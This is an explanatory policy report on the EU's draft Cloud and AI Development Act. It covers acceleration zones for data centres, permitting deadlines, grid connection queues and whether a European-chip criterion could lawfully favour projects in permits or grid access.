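# Using chip-origin and permitting rules to steer AI computing: the EU's proposed data-centre acceleration zones

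## Why would a government use permits and chips to steer AI computing?

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The graphics processor (GPU) is the best-known kind. Most accelerators sit in data centres. The EU already regulates AI systems through its AI Act of 2024. A government can also try to influence the infrastructure those systems run on, including where data centres are built, how quickly, who runs them and whose chips they contain.

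The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, is a draft EU law meant to expand data-centre capacity in the EU and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud companies. It would do this partly through acceleration zones, which are areas that EU countries would designate for faster data-centre permitting, and partly through a separate "strategic project" label. Using European chips is one of five possible qualifications for the label. The European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote, would both have to adopt the law before it took effect.

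### The parts of an AI data centre

A developer first needs land with a connection to the electricity grid, fibre-optic links and often a water supply for cooling. The developer must also get planning, building and environmental approvals before construction can start. Once the building, transformers, backup generators and cooling plant are in place, technicians install racks of servers, the computers that hold the accelerators. Fast cables join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The operator is the company that runs the machines and either uses the processing power itself or sells it.

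The industry measures data centres in megawatts or gigawatts more often than in floor space, because the grid connection limits how many chips can run at once. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. The UK government wants new sites to achieve a PUE of 1.3 or lower, according to BCLP's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026). At 1.3, a 100-megawatt site has about 77 megawatts for computing.

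The task an AI data centre performs affects where it needs to be. In *Cloud and AI development act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin (2025) explains that training a large language model takes a high-performance computer, whereas running the finished model takes servers sized to the model and the number of requests. Training can happen far from users, but some uses of a finished model must run closer to them because they need an answer within milliseconds. The Commission relies on these low-latency uses when it argues that the EU needs more data centres of its own.

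Linking permits to chips is awkward because the land, the building and the servers can all have different owners. Marcelin cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, will account for around 60% of global data-centre growth between 2023 and 2028. The consultancy also expects them to rent much of the space from colocation providers, which build data centres and let them to tenants who typically bring their own hardware. The company that applies for the permit may therefore be a landlord with no say over what its tenants install. Timing is also a problem, because a building lasts for decades and operators replace their accelerators every few years.

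### The route of one chip

Nvidia designs its GPUs, the most common AI chips, in California and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. For the most advanced accelerators, that foundry is TSMC, whose leading plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, which takes months. The processor then needs very fast memory beside it, which comes largely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Packaging, the step that mounts the processor and memory on a common base and connects them, also happens mostly in Asia. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers and ship them to a data centre that may be in Finland or Spain.

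Europe's strongest position in the chip supply chain is in manufacturing equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that foundries use to print the finest circuits. The EU therefore supplies an indispensable tool and then buys the chips made with it. Its attempts to gain a larger share of the industry have gone slowly. Marcelin notes that the European Court of Auditors forecast in 2025 that the EU's Chips Act, a 2023 law to support the semiconductor industry, would miss its target of a 20% share of the global value chain by revenue.

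"European chip" has no single obvious meaning. A company in France could design an accelerator and have it made in Taiwan, or a foundry in Germany could manufacture one for an American designer. Which of them counts depends on the wording of a law's chip-origin condition, a rule that makes a benefit depend on where companies designed or manufactured a data centre's chips. CADA's wording, "designed and/or manufactured in the Union", is generous because either is enough.

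### The problem as the Commission describes it

The Commission complains of two shortages, one of European suppliers and one of capacity.

On suppliers, it reports that EU companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stagnated since. Three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70%. (Marcelin, writing six months earlier, gave 65% for the three largest American companies, from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness, so the figure varies by source and year.) EU providers' revenue may still have grown, since the Commission describes the market as growing significantly, and 15% of a market that has doubled is worth more than 29% of the original. But because their share fell, they must have won less than 15% of any growth between 2017 and 2022, a poor record in their home market.

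The Commission says the EU's computing capacity is limited and too concentrated in a few established hubs. Marcelin cites McKinsey's finding that the United States has twice Europe's share of global data-centre capacity, although the two economies are of comparable size. Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026) puts the EU's current shortfall against demand at almost 3 gigawatts but does not give a source for the estimate. The Commission aims to triple EU capacity in the next five to seven years and to reach the needed level by 2035. These targets appear in the memorandum that introduces the proposal, but the articles on data centres do not make them binding and only require the Commission to monitor the gap. The date for tripling capacity has also varied slightly, as the European Commission (2026) told Parliament in a written answer in March that it would happen by 2030.

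The impact assessment behind CADA also aims for European providers to hold 30% of the market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. This would be hard to achieve alongside the goal of tripling capacity. If the market grew from 100 units to 300 and market share followed capacity, EU providers would have to grow sixfold, from 15 units to 90, and win 75 of the 200 new units. This is a rough estimate, since revenue does not track megawatts and the two goals have different deadlines.

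The two goals can also conflict. The quickest way to triple capacity is probably to let the companies with the most money build, and those are American. During the consultation on CADA, Finland's government raised this problem and asked for action so that the benefits of new capacity "do not primarily flow to actors outside the EU" (quoted in Marcelin).

### Where compute stands and who controls it

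In a hypothetical data centre outside Frankfurt, a German company owns the land and the hall. An American cloud company rents the hall, fills it with its own servers and sells the processing power to hospitals in France. A Californian company designed the accelerators and a Taiwanese foundry made them.

Because this compute is in the EU, German authorities can inspect the building and tax it, and EU data-protection law applies to the patients' records. But the operator's parent company also has to obey American law, and the Commission is concerned about foreign laws that apply across borders, for instance by obliging a company to hand over data it stores abroad. The Commission is also concerned that a decision taken in another country could cut off a service on which Europeans rely. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that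 Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members of the European Parliament steering CADA through it, described this risk as "someone else can switch it off".

Building more data centres in Europe does not by itself resolve either concern. The Commission argues that a lack of capacity forces European companies to send critical work through foreign hyperscalers' infrastructure, but American technology companies already own most European data centres, according to a McKinsey finding reported by Marcelin. If they owned the new sites too, the hospitals' data might travel a shorter distance but still go to an operator with the same parent company.

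The origin of a data centre's chips is separate from the nationality of its operator. An American company could operate a data centre full of European chips, and European cloud companies generally run their AI services on American-designed GPUs. A cloud operator can suspend a customer's account within minutes, but a chip that is already installed will mostly go on working whatever its designer does. The designer's power comes from controlling software support and future orders. Governments can use that power too. The United States has restricted exports of advanced accelerators since 2022, chiefly to China.

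Permitting rules mainly influence where computing capacity is built, while chip-origin conditions mainly influence who earns money from equipping it. Rules about operators would better address concerns about who controls the running service. CADA includes such rules too. Its four "Union assurance levels" grade how independent the cloud services that public bodies buy are from foreign control.

### Gates, bonuses and quotas

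European governments use permits partly because they cannot outspend the hyperscalers, which Boston Consulting Group estimates, in a figure cited in Marcelin's briefing, will need to invest around $1.8 trillion in data centres between 2024 and 2030 to keep up with demand in the United States. But governments control things that developers cannot buy. They can give a scarce resource, such as a permit, a grid connection or money, sooner or more cheaply to projects that meet a condition. This appears to cost the government very little. The Commission expects to need 25 full-time posts for the whole of CADA, 15 of which it would fill with existing staff. The larger burden falls on the national and local authorities that do the work, and on projects that are delayed when others move ahead.

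The UK's Data Centre Covenant of October 2026 is a recent example. It sets five tests, on energy costs, local communities, the environment, jobs and British suppliers, and security. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), a "strategic" data centre that meets them may qualify for government help in getting to the front of the queue for grid power. The government will also expect the most strategically important sites to contribute to the development and deployment of British AI hardware, according to BCLP.

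Levers of this kind come in three designs, and arguments about them often go wrong because people mix the designs up.

A gate denies access to any project or product that fails a condition. CADA would create one for cloud services by requiring public bodies to buy only services that meet at least the lowest assurance level. Gates are strong, but if the condition is too hard for anyone to meet, nothing gets built, which is a serious problem for a government that wants to triple capacity.

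A bonus leaves the ordinary route open and offers better terms to those who meet a condition. The UK Covenant is a bonus, and so is CADA's strategic-project label. Developers don't need the label, and they can earn it without using European chips. Trade specialists classify such measures as local-content rules, the general name for benefits tied to the use of domestic goods. Global Trade Alert (2026), a database of policies that affect foreign business, lists a "local content incentive", a term that fits a bonus, among the four measures it counts in CADA. If nobody can meet the condition, a bonus has no effect, so it doesn't harm construction.

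A quota sets a minimum share. For example, EU law requires on-demand video services to keep at least 30% European works in their catalogues. CADA's articles on data centres set no quota for chips, and the 30% market share in the impact assessment is an aim that no company would have to meet. A chip quota would have to specify whether it counts chips by number or by value. A data centre contains many cheap chips that manage power supplies and cooling, and a smaller number of very expensive accelerators, so the two measures would lead to very different requirements.

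In practice, a bonus works more like a gate when the ordinary route is worse. *Power For A Promise* gives the example of Loughton in Essex, where a developer planned a £2 billion AI data centre. Microsoft abandoned its deal for the site in October 2026, reportedly after the local grid company told the developer that it might have to wait until the early or mid-2030s for enough electricity. For a developer in that position, a place at the front of the queue is close to permission to build, so a bonus that offered one would work as a gate.

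A bonus can also be so easy to earn that it changes little. Walter Kulvik, a partner at the law firm Simmons & Simmons, told ITPro's *Data Centre Covenant* that most developers already follow principles similar to the Covenant's, and that it was unclear whether the policy would make much difference for the bigger sites. A bonus for European accelerators would be too hard to earn, because hardly any developer fills a data centre with them today.

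## How would an acceleration zone speed up a data centre?

An acceleration zone would save time because the authorities would assess and approve data centres for a whole area before any developer applied, leaving each developer with less to apply for. Every data centre in the zone would get the faster procedures, whichever chips it used. CADA's rules on zones, in Articles 10 to 13, do not depend on the origin of equipment. The European-chip criterion belongs to the separate strategic-project label in Article 14.

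It is hard to say how slow the present system is. CFG, a think tank that has itself proposed special computing zones, cites the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan for the claim that the average time to get a permit and the related environmental authorisations is often more than 48 months. This single figure covers 27 countries with very different procedures. It is also unclear whether the figure includes the time developers spend preparing their applications, so comparing it with CADA's 12-month limit can be misleading.

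### Choosing the zone

Within six months of CADA entering into force, each EU country where companies are deploying data-centre capacity would have to designate at least one zone. Article 10 sets no minimum area, so a government could comply with a single industrial estate. It would have to involve regional and local authorities, telecoms companies and electricity network operators, and to consider eight factors:

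- the location and size of the site, and the smallest and largest facilities that could go there
- present and future grid capacity, and the scope for on-site storage and clean generation
- network connectivity
- whether the zone could help to retire old copper telephone networks
- facilities that could reuse the data centres' waste heat
- the steps taken to speed up permits in the zone
- a preference for previously developed land over greenfield sites
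- how sustainably the site could function, including its emissions and its resilience to climate change

Governments only have to consider these factors, so they could still choose a site with a weak grid as a zone.

The rules on energy are more specific. Where appropriate, a government would have to analyse the energy needs of its current and future zones and the grid capacity they require, and review the analysis at least every three years. Network operators would then take "due account" of it in their development plans, and might build capacity before any customer had asked for it. This could help a zone in the long run, but it does not give any individual project a connection. *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, lists "priority grid connections" for projects that meet sustainability criteria among CADA's benefits,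 but Articles 10 to 13 contain no such priority. The nearest thing is recital 38, where the Commission urges governments to make connection procedures clear and efficient, but recitals explain a law and do not create duties of their own.

Article 10 contains little about residents, although an environmental assessment of a zone would normally include a public consultation. Van Lanschot and Diego Solier, who are jointly steering CADA through Parliament, want to change this. According to Matheson, their draft report of November 2026 called for governments to inform local communities before selecting zones and for those communities to benefit directly. The draft is not yet Parliament's position.

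### Sharing out the space inside

Article 11 covers the conditions inside a zone, starting with sustainability. A government that sets environmental requirements for data centres there would have to use indicators the EU already applies to the sector, such as energy use, water use and reused waste heat. This would standardise the measurements but let each country decide how demanding its requirements are.

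Governments would also have to ensure that resources in a zone are allocated and used on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Article 11 does not list these resources, but they presumably include land, water and shared power infrastructure. Governments would have to prevent speculative reservations, where a company holds space to keep it from others or to sell it on, and practices that shut competitors out.

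Suppose a government has a zone with room for three data centres, receives eight applications, and wants to favour the applicants that promise to install European accelerators. Article 11 doesn't mention chip origin, so whether the government may do so depends on what "non-discriminatory" means here.

There are good reasons to think a strict condition requiring European accelerators would be unlawful. It would exclude the accelerators that Google and Amazon design in the United States and build much of their business around. Colocation landlords could hardly apply, because they don't choose their tenants' hardware. And since so few European accelerators are on sale, the condition might reserve the whole zone for the customers of one or two suppliers, which looks very like the foreclosure that Article 11 prohibits. A government would also struggle to add a chip approval later, because Article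 13 allows additional permits only for activities that the zone's general permit does not cover.

On the other side, EU law generally defines discrimination as treating comparable cases differently without an objective justification. A hardware condition would apply to every operator regardless of nationality, and the government could argue that Article 14 of CADA already treats European chips as a merit. Allocation by merit also has support in Parliament, where Solier wants authorities to rank projects by their contribution to the country and region rather than rely only on the order of applications, according to Sur in English's *EU aims to boost tech sector with more investment and less bureaucracy*. He was discussing permits, particularly for grid connections, but the same reasoning could apply to plots of land.

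An entry rule that excluded every project without European chips would probably breach Article 11. A small preference for European chips between otherwise equal applicants is more likely to be allowed, but it would still have to comply with trade law and the EU's rules on the free movement of goods.

### One office to deal with

Under Article 12, a data-centre operator could ask a single information point for help with every authorisation its project needs, from the first application through the life of the site. Governments could give the job to the offices they set up under the Gigabit Infrastructure Act, a 2024 EU law on building fibre and mobile networks. The information point might coordinate planning and building permits, environmental assessments, water and waste-heat authorisations, and applications to connect to the grid.

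The information point's job is to assist. The planning, water and other authorities keep their powers, and nothing in Article 12 lets the information point overrule them. It still has some value, because a developer new to a country can lose months finding out who decides what. It would also help assess whether a project might qualify for the strategic-project label, which is the only link between a zone's procedures and European chips.

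### The environmental fast track

Article 13 would first give every zone project "strategic project" status under a different draft law, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025). Projects would get this status automatically, without competing for it or meeting any chip criterion. It is separate from CADA's own "strategic project" label, so this report calls it the fast-track environmental status.

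The status gives access to a "toolbox" with three parts, the first of which concerns nature protection. EU law allows a project that would damage a protected site to go ahead only if there is no suitable alternative, an overriding public interest requires it and the developer compensates for the damage. With the status, a project would count as being in the public interest, and authorities could treat that interest as overriding. The other two conditions would remain. This changes very little for a data centre on an old factory site far from any protected habitat.

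The second tool is tacit approval, where an authority's silence counts as consent once a deadline passes. It applies only to intermediate steps, never to the final permit, and only in countries whose law already recognises the principle. It also does not apply if the project needs an environmental impact assessment. EU law lets each country decide whether a data centre needs one, either case by case or by setting thresholds (European Commission, 2025). Countries often do require one, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on CADA. The largest sites are presumably the most likely to need an assessment, so tacit approval would tend to be unavailable for the projects that the EU most wants to speed up.

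Under the third tool, courts would handle disputes about the project through the fastest procedure that national law offers, where it has one.

The toolbox also requires projects to contribute to resilience and to either decarbonisation or resource efficiency. In CADA's recital 41, the Commission asserts that data centres do this, partly by providing the computing behind smarter electricity grids. An opponent of a site that ran on its own gas turbines might challenge that assertion in court.

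None of this is law yet, and Parliament nearly dropped the toolbox from its plans. The environment committee's lead member had proposed deleting it, according to *Better, faster, stronger* (2026), a paper by ECOS, an environmental group that supported the deletion. Parliament nevertheless adopted a position on 25 November 2026 by 367 votes to 268, with 25 abstentions, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. That position includes easier rules for strategic projects such as data centres, according to cash.ch's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben*. Negotiations with the Council come next.

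The Council agreed its own position on 30 September. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* reports that it wants an exhaustive list of eligible project types, which future EU laws could extend. The European Environmental Bureau's *EU governments gut nature protection, and permits will be no faster*, a protest by a coalition of environmental groups, says data centres and AI factories are already on the list. If that list stays in the final law and covers data centres everywhere, the environmental status would no longer be an advantage of locating in a zone.

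### A permit issued before anyone applies

The most original part of the scheme is the aggregated baseline permit. The government would complete the planning procedures and environmental assessments for each zone itself, then issue one permit authorising data centres there. Developers would need additional permits only for activities the baseline permit doesn't cover.

Article 13 excludes "installation-specific permits" from the baseline permit without explaining the term. A likely example is the emissions permit for a site's backup diesel generators, which depends on the number and type of engines. Recital 41 instead excludes grid connection permits. The recital is not binding, but it leaves little doubt that the Commission expects each developer to obtain its own connection. Under either wording, a project covered by the baseline permit would still have to wait in the queue for a grid connection.

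A government would be approving buildings before anyone had designed them, so it would probably have to set limits on matters such as height, noise and water use, and approve whatever fits within them. Its assessment would have to cover the worst building the permit allows, so tight limits are easier to assess and to defend in court. But more projects would fall outside them and need extra permits.

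There is also no deadline for issuing the baseline permit, because the six-month deadline applies only to designating the zone. If the zone needs a strategic environmental assessment, the kind EU law requires for plans, the proposed regulation on assessments would allow up to 40 days to settle its scope, up to 60 days for public consultation and seven months for the conclusion. That is more than ten months, not counting the time to write the report. Unless the government started early, a zone designated on time might have no baseline permit until well into the second year after CADA took effect. A developer who moved in before then would have the 12-month limit and the environmental status but would still need the ordinary permits.

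### Following a 100-megawatt project

A hypothetical developer plans a 100-megawatt data centre on a former steelworks. In one case the site is in an acceleration zone that already has its baseline permit, and in the other it is outside any zone. In both cases the European Commission's proposed deadlines for environmental assessments have become law, every authority uses all the time it has, and the authorities decide that the project needs a full environmental assessment. The developer is assumed to take six months to write its environmental report. The Commission left this step out of the deadlines because developers mostly do the work themselves.

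| Month | Inside a zone | Outside a zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer contacts the information point and submits its details for screening | Developer submits its details for screening |
| 2 | Authority decides that a full assessment is necessary | Same |
| 3 | Authority settles what the report must cover | Same |
| 9 | Developer submits its report and remaining applications, and the 12-month clock starts | Developer submits its report and all its applications, with no overall limit in CADA |
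| 12 | Public consultation ends | Same |
| 13 | Authority confirms that the file is complete | Same |
| 16 | Authority issues its environmental conclusion | Same |
| 21 | Deadline for all remaining permits | Planning and building permits may still be pending |
| 48 | Construction is under way, if power is available | Permits arrive, if the project takes as long as the figure CFG cites |

The two columns match until month 16 because the environmental deadlines would apply to projects everywhere. The maximum times add up to 300 days, which Parliament now wants as an overall cap, with up to 60 extra days in exceptional cases. The Council wants longer limits than the Commission proposed, so this period could be longer for both sites.

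On these assumptions, the zone would save up to 27 months. That is probably an overestimate, because the 48-month figure is for today's system and the new deadlines would shorten the ordinary route too.

A good baseline permit could shorten the timeline inside the zone. If the government had already studied noise, water and wildlife across the whole area, the authority might decide at month 2 that the project needed no full assessment. The developer could then apply at month 3 and have its permits by month 15 at the latest. Countries would not have to do such broad studies, though, and Article 12 lists environmental assessments among the procedures that the information point may coordinate, so the Commission evidently expects some projects to need them.

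The 12-month limit is weak because its starting point is unclear. It runs from the submission of a "comprehensive application", but Article 13 does not define that term or specify who decides whether an application qualifies. An authority could therefore delay the start for months by repeatedly finding documents missing. The regulation on assessments would restrict late requests for information, but only after the authority has confirmed that the file is complete, which in this example happens four months after the developer applies.

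Article 13 of CADA limits the length of the permitting procedure only for projects in zones, and Article 14 contains no permitting deadline. Some summaries nonetheless list a deadline outside zones. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, gives strategic projects 12 months inside a zone and 18 months outside one, in a table that contrasts Articles 10 to 13 with Article 14. The 18-month limit is in none of those articles, so a developer outside a zone should not plan around it. The figure may come from the Net-Zero Industry Act, a 2024 EU law on clean-technology manufacturing, which uses 12 and 18 months.

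### If the authority misses the deadline

Article 13 sets no consequence for a late decision. The developer in the example would not receive its permits automatically at month 21, and no other authority would take over the file. The toolbox wouldn't help either, because the final decision must be explicit and a project under a full assessment cannot use tacit approval.

The developer could go to a national court, and the toolbox would put the case in the fastest available procedure. But a court that finds an authority at fault for delay will usually order it to decide, and the decision may be a refusal. The Commission could also take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking the law, but that takes years and suits persistent failures better than one late permit. Article 12 also carries over the Gigabit Infrastructure Act's dispute-settlement arrangements. Those were designed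 for disputes about telecoms networks, and it is unclear what they could do about an overdue building permit.

Developers may gain more from another provision in Article 13. Where national law has a status for projects of the highest national importance, zone projects would receive it, which could get their applications handled sooner. Countries without such a status wouldn't have to create one.

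The European Environmental Bureau and its allies argue that permits are late because authorities lack money, staff and coordination, and that weakening environmental rules will not speed up any of them. These groups oppose the legislation, but companies make part of the same complaint. The European Commission received 56 substantive responses on authorisation procedures in its consultation on simplifying environmental law, 43 of them from businesses and business associations. It reports that many respondents complained of authorities' poor coordination and lack of knowledge and resources. Parliament's environment committee wants each country to assess its authorities' staffing needs within 12 months and publish the result, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Snabbare miljöprövning vann med en röst*. CADA would add to the same officials' work at first, because they would have to assess a whole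 zone before any developer had applied.

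## Who decides when a data centre gets electricity?

The grid operator decides, under rules that an independent national regulator oversees. Planning authorities have no say, so a developer could get every permit described above and still have no electricity. The operator is either a transmission operator, which runs high-voltage lines, or a distribution operator, which runs a local network. The EU has more than 2,600 distribution operators, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2026), a draft law on network charges and grid access.

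### How a queue fills up

When a developer asks for a connection, the grid operator checks whether the nearby lines and substations could carry the extra load at the busiest hours. If they could, the operator reserves the capacity. If not, the developer waits until the operator has strengthened the network. Waiting projects form the connection queue, which operators have traditionally worked through in order of application.

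Suppose a substation has 300 megawatts to spare. Company A has an option to buy a field but no customer, and it asks for 200 megawatts. A month later company B, which has a permit, finance and a tenant, asks for 150. Only 100 megawatts remain, so B waits for new equipment while A looks for someone to buy its site. If applying is cheap, A has reason to apply at several substations for the same project. The operators then count one possible data centre several times, and may plan expensive upgrades for demand that never arrives.

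The Commission found queues for grid connections in at least 16 EU countries in 2025. When it consulted operators, regulators, governments, companies and civil society groups, 66% of participants agreed that speculative and immature requests were a problem, and 56% that such requests locked up capacity. These figures measure opinion, and some participants were grid operators, who have an interest in blaming applicants rather than their own slow building. In its guidance on connections, the European Commission (2025) also blames slow permits for power lines, shortages of components and skilled workers, and grid operators' habit of building only after requests come in.

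Developers in France have planned data-centre connections totalling 18 gigawatts, according to *A quick guide on how to manage data center grid connection queues* by the newsletter writer paczyzak. In its *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026), the European Commission expects data-centre capacity in the whole EU to grow by about 16 gigawatts, from about 12 in 2025 to about 28 in 2030. The two figures don't quite measure the same thing, but France is very unlikely to add more data-centre capacity by 2030 than the Commission expects for the entire EU. The French figure is also one of the stricter national totals, whereas paczyzak warns that those for Poland and Italy include unverified requests.

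Waiting times are harder to establish than queue sizes. In the most congested parts of the Netherlands, connections can take up to ten years, according to Slaughter and May's *Grid connection*. In Ireland, the regulator's criteria more or less stopped new data-centre connections for about four years. Neither figure is an average, and a developer in the northern Netherlands, where there is more spare capacity, may wait much less. But CADA's 12-month limit on permits would make little difference to a project waiting ten years for power.

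### Ranking projects by readiness

In December 2025 the Commission published the European Grids Package, a set of proposals and guidance on building and using electricity networks. The guidance recommends a principle called "first ready, first served". The European Commission's *European grids* explains that operators would set transparent criteria for how mature a project must be, give developers milestones with penalties for missing them, and regularly remove projects that are no longer going ahead. According to the law firm Freshfields, developers would also pay reservation fees in proportion to the size of their projects. In the example above, company A would pay to reserve its 200 megawatts, and if it missed a milestone, it would lose them and B would move up.

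The guidance isn't binding, but some countries are moving the same way. On 1 February 2026, Denmark's transmission operator, Energinet, replaced first come, first served for large consumers with a system that favours mature projects, according to Moalem Weitemeyer's *First come first serve abolished* (2026). Four days later, Germany's four transmission operators proposed a similar system that would consider a project's maturity and its benefits to the grid. Existing law did not let them rank applications by objective criteria, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany maturity evaluation procedure for transmission grid connections* (2026).

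A project can be ready but not help the grid. A fully financed data centre on the wrong side of an overloaded line makes congestion worse, while one that brings a large battery or can cut its consumption at peak hours may ease it. In the Commission's consultation, 82% of participants agreed or partly agreed that grid operators could usefully consider whether a project relieves congestion, and 71% agreed or partly agreed with using wider criteria such as a project's contribution to clean energy or public services.

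Ranking projects by readiness stops speculators, but it may also favour the American hyperscalers whose market share the Commission wants to reduce, because they can buy land, pay deposits and sign up contractors earlier than a small European cloud company can. Projects can also get stuck, because banks hesitate to finance a data centre without a grid connection, and a grid operator that demands proof of finance won't offer a connection without it.

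Acceleration zones could help developers connect to the grid sooner. If grid operators accept a building permit as evidence that a project is mature, a developer who gets a permit quickly would also move up the grid connection queue. The permit would not improve the developer's place in a first-come, first-served queue.

### What CADA would do about power

Grid operators tend to wait for requests before building new capacity. The energy analyses that governments would prepare for their zones address this, but the new capacity would still come only as fast as operators can build it, and they would not have to reserve it for the zone.

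CADA's other provisions on power are weaker. In recital 38 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission urges governments to make it easier for data centres to get flexible connection agreements. Under these agreements, the grid operator connects a customer before it finishes strengthening the network, and in return may limit the customer's consumption when the network is full. A 100-megawatt data centre might get its full supply except on winter evenings, when it would get 60 megawatts.

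How useful that is depends on what the data centre does. A company training a model can pause for a few hours at some cost, but one answering hospitals' requests would need batteries or generators to keep running. Data centres can also earn money by selling this flexibility to grid operators. But these operators could come to rely on flexible agreements and put off expanding the grid. The Commission's draft law on network charges says that such agreements must not delay necessary upgrades.

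Under CADA, a project can earn credit towards the strategic-project label by contributing to grid stability and meeting needs that the system operator has assessed. Article 14 does not give projects with the label a faster grid connection. Jones Day suggests that data centres with European chips may qualify for priority connections and lower network fees, but CADA's articles provide for neither.

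The draft law on network charges comes closest to giving acceleration zones grid priority. In recital 28, the Commission wants countries to be able to set up areas with available or planned grid capacity where users such as data centres get faster access. A government could presumably give its acceleration zones this status, but it wouldn't have to. The draft was still at first reading in November 2026, according to *Electricity market* (2026), from the automated legislative tracker BILL.

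### The three-party agreements

The energy roadmap, which the Commission published on the same day as CADA, takes a voluntary approach. The Commission promised to publish a model "tripartite agreement" in the second half of 2026, which data-centre operators, energy companies and public authorities could adapt locally.

Each party has something that the others need. The grid operator needs to know early how much power a data centre will use and when. The developer needs to know where the grid has capacity, and public authorities want waste heat for local homes and less strain on water supplies. According to the roadmap, the model could cover all of these needs, along with new clean generation, flexible connections and a "use it or lose it" rule for reserved capacity.

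In June, 14 associations signed a declaration of intent to cooperate, according to the European Commission's *Flagship projects on AI for grids and data centre sustainability* (2026). One of them is EU DSO Entity, the EU's association of electricity distribution operators, as its *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy* confirms. The associations' signatures don't commit any company to a particular site, so it is too early to say whether the cooperation will work.

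The law firm Jones Day tells clients that operators who engage early "may secure favorable grid access and policy treatment". Early talks could well help a developer choose a better site or accept a flexible connection sooner. But a grid operator has to treat all applicants without discrimination, so it can't sell a place in the queue through a private agreement. The Commission says it will consider legislation if necessary.

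### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland requires large data centres to provide power of their own. In November 2021 its regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU said a moratorium wasn't appropriate, but its criteria were strict enough to amount to one in practice, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

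The CRU replaced those rules on 12 December 2025. The new policy applies only to data centres and covers all new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). For sites above 10 megavolt-amperes, which is roughly 10 megawatts, DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists criteria including:

- new dispatchable generation on or near the site, meaning plant that can produce power on demand
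- new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data centre's annual consumption
- the location of the data centre

The renewable requirement is large. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 876 gigawatt-hours, and the required 80% of that is about 700. If wind turbines produce 30% of their maximum output on average, the developer would need around 270 megawatts of them. Real data centres rarely run at full power, so the actual figure would be lower, but each site would still need a big wind farm. *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, by the lawyers O'Neill and Loughrey, describes the policy as a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. The policy is a gate in the sense used earlier, and it will favour companies rich enough to finance power stations.

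In congested areas, the Dutch regulator, the ACM, gives priority first to projects that relieve congestion, then to safety-critical infrastructure and essential public services. Everyone else waits in order of application. Data centres have no priority of their own, although Slaughter and May notes that they may qualify indirectly. For example, a data centre might qualify by installing batteries to relieve a crowded line.

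EUDCA, the European data-centre association, has asked the EU to harmonise priority access to the grid for critical and essential sectors and to include data centres among them. But giving some users priority makes others wait longer. The Commission's draft law would let regulators prioritise households, small businesses, public services, energy-intensive industry, transport and data centres. If a regulator prioritised all of them, few users would be left behind them in the queue.

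### Could European chips move a project up the queue?

A government that wanted data centres with European accelerators to get electricity sooner or more cheaply couldn't simply order its energy regulator to favour them, because the Electricity Directive of 2019 requires regulators to act independently of governments. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany under the previous directives, partly because the German government had set rules on network charges and access that the regulator should have decided.

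Lower network charges are harder to justify. Under the Commission's draft, regulators could set special charges for data centres only if they can show that data centres' consumption profile has a proportionally lower or higher impact on network costs. Gleiss Lutz's *Harmonising network charges across the EU* gives the same interpretation. Two data centres that draw the same power at the same hours in the same place cost the grid the same amount, whoever designed their chips. An accelerator that used less electricity would reduce its owner's bill whether it was European or American.

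A government could still pay part of a developer's electricity bill from its own budget, as Chinese local governments have reportedly done for data centres that use domestic chips. This subsidy would be subject to the EU's State aid rules. According to the Commission's draft, those rules can allow help with connection costs and network charges, but its example is helping industry switch to electricity, a very different purpose from rewarding developers for buying particular chips.

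Queue position is less clear-cut. Criteria unrelated to energy can also be lawful, and the Dutch order already favours essential public services for reasons unrelated to the grid. Article 18d of the draft law would go further by letting regulators rank users within a category such as data centres and consider "economic, environmental and social benefits". A regulator might argue that orders for European chips are an economic benefit.

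The argument has problems. The criteria would have to be objective, transparent and non-discriminatory. The Dutch priorities are based on what people lose if a user has no power, which differs between a hospital and a warehouse but not between two data centres that offer the same service with different chips. The benefit of a European chip also arises mostly where companies design or make it, which may be in a different country from the congested substation. In recital 28, the Commission's examples of data centres that regulators could favour over others cover flexible consumption, on-site storage, additional clean generation and sustainable use of resources, but not chips.

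A strict preference for European chips would therefore probably fail, even if Article 18d became law as drafted. A small bonus among otherwise equal projects might be defensible under the draft article, but less so under the current rules, which don't spell out what regulators may consider. The European Parliament (2025) asked for an amendment to the directive to add transparent criteria for priority connections, which suggests that it found the present text too vague.

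Chip origin might have more influence indirectly. A regulator could decide that CADA's strategic projects bring economic benefits and rank them higher, and some of those projects would have earned the label partly by using European chips. A rival could still challenge the ranking, but it would be much easier to defend than a preference based on chip origin alone, because projects can also earn the label by serving hospitals or stabilising the grid.

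Great Britain is outside EU electricity law, so it has more freedom to use a measure like the Data Centre Covenant. According to Slaughter and May's *Securing grid access*, Great Britain's connection reforms favour projects that are both ready and strategically important.

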